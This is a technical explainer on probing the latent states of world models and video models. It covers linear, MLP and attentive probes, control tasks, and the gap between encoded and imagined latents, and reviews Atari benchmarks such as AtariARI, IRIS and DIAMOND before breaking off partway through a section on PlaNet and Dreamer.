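# Reading objects and physical properties from the latent states of world models and video models

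## What a probe measures, and why imagined states are a separate test

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an agent's actions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) uses the term somewhat more widely, for any learned system whose internal representations hold structure reusable for prediction, imagination or planning. The modern version dates from 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built an agent out of three parts. One network compressed each image into a vector, a second predicted the next vector, and a linear controller learned to act inside those predictions (*From Generation to Simulation*, 2026).

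Such a vector is a latent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, reduce a latent world model to two functions:

$$z_t = h(x_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t).$$

The encoder $h$ turns the observations $x$ and actions $a$ so far into an encoded latent $z$. The predictor $f$ takes $z$ and the next action and outputs an imagined latent $\hat z$ for the next moment, without access to that moment's observation. Feeding $\hat z$ back into the predictor repeatedly gives a chain of imagined latents called a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon.

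Self-supervised video models, which are closely related to world models, learn from unlabelled video by filling in parts hidden during training. Meta's V-JEPA 2 has an encoder and a predictor that predicts latents for hidden or future patches, so it too produces imagined latents. VideoMAE-v2 learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, and its developers keep only the encoder after training.

A planner built on a world model tries out many action sequences inside the predictor, scores the resulting latents and carries out the best sequence. The score may be just the distance between the last imagined latent and the latent of a goal image. Someone overseeing a warehouse robot would also want to know where the plan leaves, for example, the glass on the edge of the shelf or the person in the aisle. The imagined latents may contain this information, but nobody can read it from a few hundred numbers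 by eye. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) points out that a planning model has to keep track of things that have left view, such as a coin in a closed hand. Reading the latents matters even more in these cases, because the overseer can't see the hidden object in the camera image either.

Planners can also use such readings. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed each imagined latent of LeWorldModel, a small planning model, through a frozen network that outputs physical coordinates, and scored plans by their distance from the goal in those coordinates. This produced higher returns than comparing latents directly. When a planner relies on these readings, an error in them affects its actions as well as what its overseer believes.

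What a latent contains depends on the training signal, and three signals are common. The first is pixel reconstruction, in which a decoder rebuilds the image from the latent. This rewards keeping anything visible, but in proportion to its area. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large irrelevant background can therefore crowd out a small important object. DreamerV3, an agent that learns by practising in its own rollouts, combines pixel reconstruction with reward prediction and a term that pulls its imagined and encoded latents towards each other. The second signal is latent prediction, used in the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The loss is the distance between $\hat z_{t+1}$ and the encoded $z_{t+1}$, with no pixels involved. An encoder could bring that loss to zero by giving every observation the same vector, a failure called collapse, so these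 models need a safeguard. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA are both JEPAs, but they use different safeguards. LeWorldModel adds a loss term that pushes the latents towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, while V-JEPA takes its target latents from a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's. The third signal is reward prediction, which gives a model no incentive to keep an object that is irrelevant to the reward. TD-MPC2, a planner without a pixel decoder, combines reward and value prediction with latent prediction. Video diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from video, are closest to pixel reconstruction.

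### Probes and scores

A probe is a small model that predicts a known property from frozen latents. Researchers run the world model over recorded episodes and store each latent with the property's true value, such as a block's position in the simulator. They then fit the probe on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. If the probe beats suitable controls on the held-out pairs, that kind of probe can decode the property from the latents.

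The commonest kind is linear. It reads a value as a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates, $\hat y = w^\top z + b$, and ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top z_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

On centred data the solution is $w = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top y$, where the rows of $Z$ are latents. The penalty $\lambda$ is usually tiny, for example $10^{-4}$ in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) and $10^{-6}$ in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026). When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, even a tiny penalty selects the one with the smallest squared length.

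An MLP probe passes the latent through one or more nonlinear layers before making a prediction. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used two, with 128 and 64 units. Attentive probes suit video models, which produce a latent for every patch and time step. A linear probe needs these latents averaged into one vector first, which can obscure where and when something happened, so Joseph and colleagues pair their linear probes with attentive ones. An attentive probe keeps the patches separate and learns how much weight to give each. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used an attentive probe with one layer that mixes information across patches and another that combines them into a prediction.

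For continuous variables the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

the share of the variable's variance that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean every time scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. Negative values do turn up: when *Decision-Metric Alignment* removed the term that keeps LeWorldModel from collapsing, a linear probe for the physical state scored −6.14.

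Other papers report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely readings and true values follow a straight line. On encoded latents, it hardly matters whether a paper reports correlation or R². *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), which reproduces LeWorldModel on the simple navigation task TwoRoom, reports an R² of 0.9977 and a correlation of 0.9988 for the same ridge probe. But a constant offset in the readings lowers R² without changing the correlation. If a probe places every object exactly ten centimetres too far left, its correlation is still 1, even though its R² can fall below zero. Readings from imagined latents could easily drift in this way, so a high correlation on them is weaker evidence than a high R².

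When the property is a category, many papers use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). A probe that always predicts "no enemy on screen" can have high accuracy when enemies are rare, but its F1 for enemies is zero. Work on Atari games uses F1 to score probes, with whole numbers from the console's memory as labels.

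If an MLP probe does much better than a linear one, the latent probably holds the property in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a clear example by passing the state of CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole to swing upright, through a fixed, exactly invertible nonlinear map. Linear probes then did poorly, while MLP probes kept an R² of 1. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring* calls such an encoding entangled. For video, Punzo and colleagues tested probes on near-identical pairs of clips, one physically plausible and one not, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both clips right. On V-JEPA's latents, the linear probe got about 48% of pairs right, the MLP probe 88% and the attentive probe 95%. In TwoRoom, the MLP probe's R² was 0.9994, barely above the linear probe's 0.9977.

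The gap could also arise because a bigger probe can do more of the computation itself, in which case the score depends as much on the probe as on the latent.

### Controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A raw image is one such representation. Working with language models, they paired the real task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on with a control task. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while an MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%.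 The MLP was therefore only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much more able to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks, which test whether a probe can learn random labels. Its probing method learned random labels with 74.48% accuracy, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because a representation that clearly marks each word's identity makes any labelling by word easy to memorise.

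For continuous targets, researchers usually shuffle the labels instead. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) permutes the target values, refits the probe, and reports one minus the ratio of the real error to the control error. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report much the same ratio as a percentage, with 100% meaning no better than the shuffled control. Shuffling is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's control, where words recur between training and test data and a probe can score well by memorising them. Exact physical states seldom recur, so a probe fitted on shuffled positions can do little except guess near the mean. Shuffling still detects leaks between training and test data. When Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probe on V-JEPA with labels randomised inside each pair, its accuracy on single clips fell from 97% to 51%, so the probe's capacity alone had not produced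 the original result.

Comparing a trained encoder with one that has random, untrained weights tests whether training put the property in the latent state. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show why this comparison is needed in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* In their simulation, which had two underlying variables, a linear probe on a random network reached an R² close to 1 once the network had about 100 output features. LeWorldModel's latents have 192 coordinates, and the version of DreamerV3 that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested has 1,536. Real images are much messier than the simulated data, so a random encoder may do worse on them, but that has to be tested. The paper also reports that good decoding inside the training range need not carry over outside it. Random networks of small and moderate width were decoded less accurately than trained ones on new ranges,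 even where the two had matched within the training range.

A probe on raw pixels gives another baseline. If one bright object of constant size moves over a plain background, its position is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a linear probe can read it from the pixels alone. But a single frame does not contain the object's velocity. To check for shortcuts that don't depend on motion, Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of each clip or repeated one frame throughout. The attentive probe scored 95% on V-JEPA, and its score dropped by 23 points with shuffled frames and by 84 with a single repeated frame.

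How researchers split the data also matters, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. To avoid this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider split the data by whole episodes, with 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, and Punzo and colleagues keep all clips of a scene in the same set.

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. *Decision-Metric Alignment* compared four non-collapsed variants of LeWorldModel on PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into place. Linear probes read the state with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90 in all four, but planning success ranged from 49% to 93%.

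### From encoded to imagined latents

Everything so far concerns moments that the camera recorded. A good probe score on those moments doesn't measure how well the predictor works, because the predictor took no part in producing the latent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrate this with an artificial planner whose latent is the true state of CartPole and whose predictor is the true simulator plus noise. As they increased the noise, rewards fell and rollouts became less accurate, but the probes still scored a perfect 1. Making a latent easier to read also doesn't necessarily make it easier to predict. In *JEPA-x* (2026), two training methods that made a manipulated object's position easier to decode did little to reduce rollout drift.

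A transfer test checks this directly by fitting a probe on encoded latents, freezing it, and applying it to imagined ones. If the probe then places a cup in the wrong spot, the latents may never have contained the cup's position. Another possibility is that the predictor got the future wrong, so the imagined latent represents a cup somewhere else. Or the prediction may be right and the probe wrong, because the imagined latent is unlike the probe's training data.

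Reading the encoded latent of the same moment isolates the case of missing information. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, turn this into a measurement. With a frozen probe $D$, true state $s_{t+1}$ and a squared error $d$ scaled by each variable's variance, they compute

$$E_{\text{repr}} = d\big(D(z_{t+1}), s_{t+1}\big), \quad E_{\text{pred}} = d\big(D(\hat z_{t+1}), s_{t+1}\big), \quad E_{\text{excess}} = E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}} .$$

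If the probe already reads the encoded latent badly, the error comes from the encoder or the probe rather than the predictor. This was the case on OGBench-Cube, a simulated task of moving cubes, where $E_{\text{excess}}$ was only 0.3% of $E_{\text{pred}}$. Someone who looked only at $E_{\text{pred}}$ would have attributed all of the error to prediction. A perfect predictor has an excess of exactly zero with any probe, because its imagined latents equal the encoded ones.

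A positive excess error still combines the model's wrong predictions with the probe's misreadings. Cheung and He checked this by measuring the distance between imagined and encoded latents without using a probe. Across fifteen checkpoints of a model trained on PushT, average distance and average excess error had a correlation of 0.85. For individual transitions, the correlation was 0.012. The check therefore supports comparing averages between checkpoints, which is how they use it, but it gives an overseer much less reason to trust the reading of one particular plan.

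Separating the two requires a refitted probe, trained from scratch on imagined latents with the true future states as labels. If it succeeds where the transferred probe failed, the information was there in a different form. Xie and Alanwar ran both probes on V-JEPA 2. The transferred probe almost never found a hidden ball in the predictor's output, while a refitted probe still distinguished the scenes. If the refitted probe fails too, the predictor has most likely lost the variable or got it wrong. A refitted probe can also succeed when the prediction is wrong, because it can learn to correct a consistent error. If a predictor always puts the cup two centimetres too far left, the probe will learn to add the two centimetres back.

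All the scores above take their labels from what actually happened, so they can count a correct reading of a mistaken prediction as an error. If the predictor expects the cup to stay on the table but it falls, a probe that reads "on the table" has read the prediction correctly and is still marked wrong. That reading would be useful to an overseer because it shows what the plan assumes.

### An invented example with two coordinates

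This example is made up and simpler than any real model. An object has position $x$, and the encoder always produces the latent $(x, x)$. Three linear probes, with weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, all read $x$ perfectly from every encoded latent, as does any other linear probe whose weights add up to 1.

Now the object will be at $x = 12$, and the predictor outputs $(12, 8)$. The probes read 12, 8 and 10.

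No amount of encoded data favours one probe over the others, because the two coordinates are always equal in encoded latents. With a very small penalty, ridge regression settles on the third probe, $(0.5, 0.5)$, because its squared length is 0.5 and that of the other two is 1. That reason has nothing to do with the future, and the chosen probe reads 10 from the imagined latent. The encoded latent of the same moment, $(12, 12)$, gives 12 with all three probes, so missing information did not cause the error, but the actual cause is still unknown. Suppose researchers then collect many imagined latents and find that the first coordinate keeps following the true position while the second wanders. A probe refitted on these would arrive at $(1, 0)$ and read 12, which would show that the prediction was correct and the error came from the ridge probe.

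If the predictor had output $(10, 10)$ instead, the ridge probe would still have read 10, and so would the other two. In that case, the prediction would be wrong, but every probe would read it accurately. The ridge reading alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, give evidence from a single chaotic physical system that a decoder can misread imagined latents. Their model forecasts the system, and its decoder, which turns latents back into the physical field, normally trains only on latents at most one step from an observation. As they widened the latent from 16 to 48 coordinates, the time for which this standard model's forecasts stayed accurate fell from 3.00 to 2.27 time units. They suggest that a wider latent has more directions that are missing from the decoder's training data,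 and that rollouts move in those directions. Training the decoder on rollouts as well reversed the trend. That training also changes the encoder and predictor, so part of the gain comes from better predictions. But on imagined latents equally far from the encoded ones, the decoder trained on rollouts still had the lower error (0.28 against 0.38 at one such distance), which suggests that misreading is a separate cause of forecast error.

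A decoder trained on encoded latents does not always misread imagined ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026) trained an image decoder this way for a hierarchical version of LeWorldModel and found that imagined latents were still highly decodable, with a moderate loss of fidelity. The result was less clear in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), where irrelevant blocks either vanished or appeared in the wrong place in decoded rollouts of a block-lifting task. The paper says the decoder invented the misplaced blocks. That may be so, but the images would look the same if the predictor had moved the blocks.

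## Atari games: encoders and learned simulators

An Atari 2600 keeps the state of a running game in 128 bytes of memory, so anyone who knows what each byte means can label every frame with exact positions and scores. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) worked out the meanings for 22 games by reading commented disassemblies of the code. Their benchmark, the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI), has 308 variables in five categories. Three categories cover the screen positions of the player's character, small objects such as balls and missiles, and other sprites such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. A fourth covers scores, clocks, lives and similar displays. The fifth is a mixed group that includes whether each brick in Breakout is still there.

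A byte has 256 possible values, so the probe is a linear classifier with 256 outputs. For each value $k$, it computes $w_k^\top z + b_k$ from the latent $z$, then picks the value with the highest result. Anand and colleagues fitted one probe per variable on 35,000 frames, used 5,000 more to decide when to stop training, and tested on 10,000. They kept duplicates of training frames out of the test set and dropped variables that hardly vary. This method scores positions harshly, because if the ball is at 80, an answer of 81 is as wrong as an answer of 200. A probe that is usually close can therefore have a low F1. For the same reason, these scores can't be compared with the R² values that later work reports for the same games.

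All the encoders had the same convolutional architecture and turned one greyscale frame into 256 numbers, so the benchmark provides little information about motion. Two encoders learned from pixels: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses and rebuilds a frame, and a model that predicts the next frame. Two others, contrastive predictive coding (CPC) and the paper's own ST-DIM, learned by distinguishing true pairs of observations from false ones. The baselines were an untrained network and a classifier that always guesses the most common value. A supervised network, trained end to end on the labels, gave a rough upper bound.

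### The ST-DIM objective

ST-DIM (Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax) trains on pairs of consecutive frames, in batches of 64 pairs. Its task is to recognise which of the 64 second frames really followed a given first frame, and it has to do so patch by patch. Write $\phi(x)$ for the whole latent of frame $x$, and $\phi_{m,n}(x)$ for the encoder's intermediate features at grid position $(m,n)$, which depend on about a sixteenth of the frame. The global-local loss is

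$$\mathcal L_{GL} = \sum_{m,n} -\log \frac{\exp\big(\phi(x_t)^\top W_g\, \phi_{m,n}(x_{t+1})\big)}{\sum_{x' \in B} \exp\big(\phi(x_t)^\top W_g\, \phi_{m,n}(x')\big)},$$

where $B$ contains the second frames of the whole batch and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. A blind guess costs $\log 64 \approx 4.2$ at each position, and a confident correct answer costs almost nothing. A second, local-local loss has the same form but compares a patch with the same patch one frame later, replacing $\phi(x_t)$ with $\phi_{m,n}(x_t)$ and $W_g$ with another matrix $W_l$. Because the score is a simple product of the two sets of features, training favours information that is linearly predictable. That probably helps ST-DIM on a benchmark with linear probes.

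These are the mean F1 scores on frames from an agent that acts at random:

| Variables | Commonest value | Untrained network | VAE | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other sprites | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
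| Score, clock, lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Mean over games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The untrained network reaches 0.44, so much of what a probe recovers does not depend on training. The VAE scores slightly lower. Small objects are the hardest category for every trained encoder, including the supervised one. On frames from a skilled player, ST-DIM's mean score falls to 0.62 and its small-object score to 0.41, perhaps because a skilled player reaches more varied situations.

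Anand and colleagues also probed the skilled player's network, which had learned from reward alone. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames. They call this result preliminary.

### Lost balls and lost boxers

The frames measure 160 by 210 pixels, so a model that erases a ball covering eight pixels would get only 0.02% of the image wrong. A VAE's training loss also penalizes the information stored in its latent, and storing the ball's position reduces the reconstruction error very little. In Pong, the VAE scored 0.09, lower than the untrained network's 0.17, while ST-DIM scored 0.81.

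Models that predict pixels may also leave the ball out because doing so can reduce their error. Suppose the ball has area $A$ and is equally likely to be in any of $k$ separate places, and each completely wrong pixel adds 1 to the squared error. Drawing the ball in one of those places gives an average error of $2A(1 - 1/k)$, because a wrong guess adds a false ball and omits the true one. Leaving it out gives an error of $A$. The lowest average error, $A(1 - 1/k)$, comes from painting a faint ball in all $k$ places. With ten places, these errors are $1.8A$, $A$ and $0.9A$, so leaving the ball out is nearly as good as the optimum and much better than drawing it in one place.

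ST-DIM avoids this because its loss is computed over patches instead of pixels, and the patch containing the ball carries as much weight as any other. When Anand and colleagues removed the patches and compared only whole latents, the small-object score fell from 0.51 to 0.37.

Contrastive losses have a different weakness, which is clearest in Boxing. The time on the on-screen clock is almost enough to identify a frame's successor in a batch. An encoder can therefore solve the training task by representing the clock and not the boxers, and the loss then provides little training signal for anything else. CPC scored 0.79 on the clock but only 0.19 and 0.04 on the player's horizontal and vertical position. The pixel-prediction model scored 0.27 on the clock and 0.54 and 0.43 on the player, since the boxers are large and the clock digits are small. ST-DIM scored 0.92 on the clock and 0.56 and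 0.37 on the player. Most patches contain no clock, so matching them requires other information.

### Later encoders and masked frames

Later papers kept the benchmark but changed the encoder. *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (2023) introduced DIM-UA, which has several output heads instead of one. *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning* (2024) describes DIM-UA, with four heads of 4,096 units each, as the state of the art. The 2019 encoders had 256 units in total. A wider latent gives a linear probe more features to use, so comparisons are fair only between encoders of equal width, as in the 2023 paper.

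In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023) masked a random 40% of each frame in 20 games. An ST-DIM encoder pretrained on full frames scored 0.34 on the masked frames, compared with 0.70 on full ones. They then masked only the first frame of each training pair, so the encoder had to match a masked frame to a complete successor. This raised the score on masked frames to 0.64, and the small-object score from 0.21 to 0.47. The masking rate in pretraining didn't have to match the rate at test time, and even an encoder pretrained with 80% of each frame masked scored 0.50.

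The supervised network scored only 0.33 on masked frames, but an encoder of the same design reached 0.64, so 0.33 can hardly be the upper limit. The supervised network more likely had too little labelled data to learn to cope with the masks. The task is easier than following a hidden object because it doesn't require remembering an object that has left view. If the mask covers pixels independently, an eight-pixel ball disappears completely in fewer than one frame in a thousand, and the encoder can usually see several of its pixels.

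### Probe scores and game scores

None of this shows that a better probe score makes a better agent. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) compared nine ways of pretraining an encoder, using 1.5 million frames from each of nine games. They fitted a linear probe to the frozen latents to detect whether a reward occurs in the current state. They also trained agents on the same frozen encoders for 100,000 steps per game and averaged the agents' human-normalised scores.

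If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s rank by reward-probe F1 and its rank by game score, Spearman's rank correlation over $n = 9$ methods is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{9 \times 80} = 0.933 .$$

Each data point is one of the nine pretraining methods, averaged over nine games. Within single games the relation was much noisier, and it was significant at the 1% level in only three of the nine games. A probe that predicts an expert's next action gave a weaker correlation, 0.39.

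Zhang and colleagues also ran the AtariARI probes on the four games that both benchmarks share. The probe scores had a correlation of 0.527 with game scores, against 0.782 for the reward probe. With so few methods, the gap could be due to chance. A real gap would make sense, though, because AtariARI weights all variables equally, whether or not they matter for play, whereas a reward probe tests only for the outcome on which the agent is judged. An overseer would want the broader set of variables, since an object that never affects the score could still matter to them.

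The relation may not hold for planners either. The four LeWorldModel variants in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* differed widely in planning success, but action probes, like state probes, barely distinguished them. The action probes' R² differed by only about 0.03 between variants, both for the action between two latents and for the next action towards a goal.

In an appendix to the reward-probe study, Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing imagined latents by applying reward probes to the predictor's outputs. The methods' F1 scores were between about 53 and 70 out of 100 on encoded latents, but fell to between 30 and 40 five steps ahead and between 25 and 30 ten steps ahead. Rewards are rare in this data, and a probe that always predicted a reward would score about 8, so the predicted latents still carry some information about reward. It is unclear from the appendix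 whether they refitted the probes, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from probes fitting the predicted latents poorly rather than from lost information.

The ranking also changed between encoded and predicted latents. Encoders trained to predict the output of a frozen random network had the best encoded latents, though their score of 67.7 was almost the same as the closest rival's 67.5. At ten steps, their predictions scored 27.5, below that rival's 30.2. The paper suggests that a harder prediction target forces the encoder to keep more detail but makes the predictor perform worse. The differences are small, but they suggest that an encoder's score is not a reliable guide to how well its predictor works.

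### IRIS and DIAMOND

The encoders above only summarise frames, apart from the ones with predictors in that appendix. IRIS and DIAMOND are agents that learn a full simulator of a game from about two hours of real play and practise inside it. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, built IRIS from an autoencoder and a transformer. The autoencoder turns each 64-by-64 frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. The transformer predicts the next frame's tokens one by one from past tokens and actions, and a decoder turns these predictions back into an image for the agent.

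Sixteen tokens with 512 possible values each hold 144 bits per frame, which is sometimes too few. In Alien, the autoencoder often erased the player's character and misplaced rewards. When the tokens omitted the character, no predictor or probe could have recovered it from them. With 64 tokens, the autoencoder reconstructed both the character and the rewards. The larger code more than doubled the agent's score in Asterix but raised its score in Alien by only 36%.

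*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduces DIAMOND, a world model that predicts images directly. It generates each frame by starting from noise and removing it in steps, guided by recent frames and actions. The new frame becomes part of the input for the next one. DIAMOND therefore has no separate compressed state to probe, only the activations inside its denoising network. This network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a small bottleneck and expands it again, with skip connections that carry detail past the bottleneck.

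Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (a different Zhang from the one behind the reward probes), fitted ridge and MLP probes to every layer of both models. The study used 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, labels from AtariARI and five-fold cross-validation. The best layers gave these R² values in Breakout:

| Variable | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, MLP | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, MLP |
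|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Pong, linear probes read the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND. Zhang attributes these better results to Pong's simpler screen, which has no bricks.

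Probe scores vary much more across layers in DIAMOND than in IRIS. In IRIS, the score for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout stays at 0.84 or 0.85 through all ten transformer layers. In DIAMOND, the linear probe's score falls as low as −1.45 in the early layers, rises to 0.78 in the deepest encoder stage and 0.81 at the bottleneck, and drops again in the decoder. At one decoder layer, the linear probe scores −0.27 and the MLP probe 0.91. Zhang concludes that both models represent the game state approximately linearly, and that DIAMOND concentrates this representation at its bottleneck.

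### What the probing study supports

A model could get near-perfect results for paddle and score by copying its input, since a linear probe on raw pixels already recovers both with an R² above 0.99. The ball is a more informative test, but its vertical position, which determines when it will reach the paddle, is only moderately decodable in Breakout.

The raw-pixel baseline has scores for the ball like −1.31, far worse than guessing the mean, which suggests that the probe fitted noise in its training data. A lightly penalised ridge probe can easily do that here, because a colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values and each fold trains on only 8,000 frames. With a stronger penalty, the pixel baseline might do much better. The untrained-network control is even less credible. It scored −1.14 on the paddle, which is plainly linear in the pixels, whereas the untrained network in the AtariARI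 benchmark had a respectable F1 of 0.51 in Breakout.

Overfitting could also explain part of DIAMOND's profile, since a U-Net's early and late layers have many more activations than its bottleneck. The early layers must carry some information about the ball, because the bottleneck receives its input through them. The profile shows where this linear probe works, not necessarily where the model stores that information.

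For IRIS, a probe on the tokenizer alone scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds 0.02. Zhang takes this to mean that the tokenizer handles space and the transformer handles time. That is plausible, but probes for positions in single frames can't test it. A probe for the ball's velocity, or for its position several steps later, would have been more informative about the transformer.

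Zhang also tried to show that IRIS uses these representations by shifting the activations $h$ in one of the transformer's middle layers. The shifted activations were $h' = h + \alpha \hat w$, where $\hat w$ is the unit vector in the direction of a probe's weights. Zhang measured the resulting change in the predicted distribution over next tokens with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The correlation between KL divergence and the size of the shift, $|\alpha|$, was 0.97 for both ball coordinates and for the paddle.

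Almost any direction would give this result. For small shifts,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, \hat w^\top F \hat w,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Unless the output ignores $\hat w$ completely, the divergence grows with $\alpha^2$. And for shifts spaced evenly upwards from zero, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15}/4$, or 0.97. The study reports no shifts along random directions of the same length, so there is nothing to show that the probe directions are special. The size of the effect is more informative. At $\alpha = 40$ the paddle direction produced a divergence of 0.033 and the ball directions about 0.002, so the output is much more sensitive to the former. By comparison, overwriting the token for the corner with the score and some of the bricks produced a divergence above 1. Even a large effect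 wouldn't show that the predicted ball had moved the right way, which would require decoding the shifted predictions.

### From observed frames to rollouts

All of Zhang's probes read activations from recorded frames, so their high scores don't show what happens to the ball in a long rollout. The IRIS paper shows one Pong sequence in which the model, given two real frames and the true actions, reproduced the ball, the paddles and a change of score exactly. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, looked for failures more systematically. They froze the simulators of five agents, including DIAMOND and DreamerV3, and let a policy trained in the real game play inside each for 512 steps. All five made visible errors. The ball vanished or reversed direction in mid-flight, and in a DIAMOND rollout the player's paddle disappeared. The rollouts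 had looked consistent when the agents used their original policies, which had trained alongside the simulators.

Lu and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch inside the frozen simulators and tested them in real Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. DIAMOND's original agent had scored 19.7, but the new agent trained in its simulator scored −9.6. This result comes from a reproduction with a single training run, so the simulator may not be the same network that Zhang probed. Still, a simulator can evidently be poor for training Pong policies even with an R² of 0.98 for the ball on observed frames.

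Their remedy follows from the earlier arithmetic about pixels. They added a loss that covers only the ball. If $M$ is the set of pixels marked as belonging to it, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{\max(1, |M|)} \sum_{i \in M} (\hat x_i - x_i)^2 .$$

Dividing by the number of marked pixels makes a small object count as much as a large one. Scores of policies trained on images from the resulting simulators improved from −9.6 to −1.0 with DIAMOND and from −19.2 to −13.4 with DreamerV3, still far below 21. Both models also tracked the ball better in their rollouts. Simulus, which like IRIS has a separate tokenizer and predictor, used the extra loss only in its tokenizer. Its policies improved from −16.8 to −5.1, but its rollouts did not clearly improve.

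## PlaNet and Dreamer: recovering simulator state from a recurrent latent

DreamerV3, one of the agents whose Pong rollouts went wrong, splits its latent into two parts. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced this design, called a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), in PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated robots from camera images. The first part, $h$, is a deterministic memory, which holds 200 numbers in PlaNet. The second, $z$, is sampled from a distribution that the model recomputes at every step. PlaNet's $z$ has 30 continuous numbers, while DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 use discrete variables for $z$.

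### How the model works

Each step involves three networks:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

The recurrent network $f$ first computes the memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, the previous $z$ and the last action. If there is a camera image $x_t$, the encoder combines it with $h_t$ and outputs a distribution $q$, the posterior. The model draws $z_t$ from $q$, and the encoded latent is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$. Without an image, the model draws $\hat z_t$ from the prior $p$, which depends only on $h_t$, and the imagined latent is $(h_t, \hat z_t)$.

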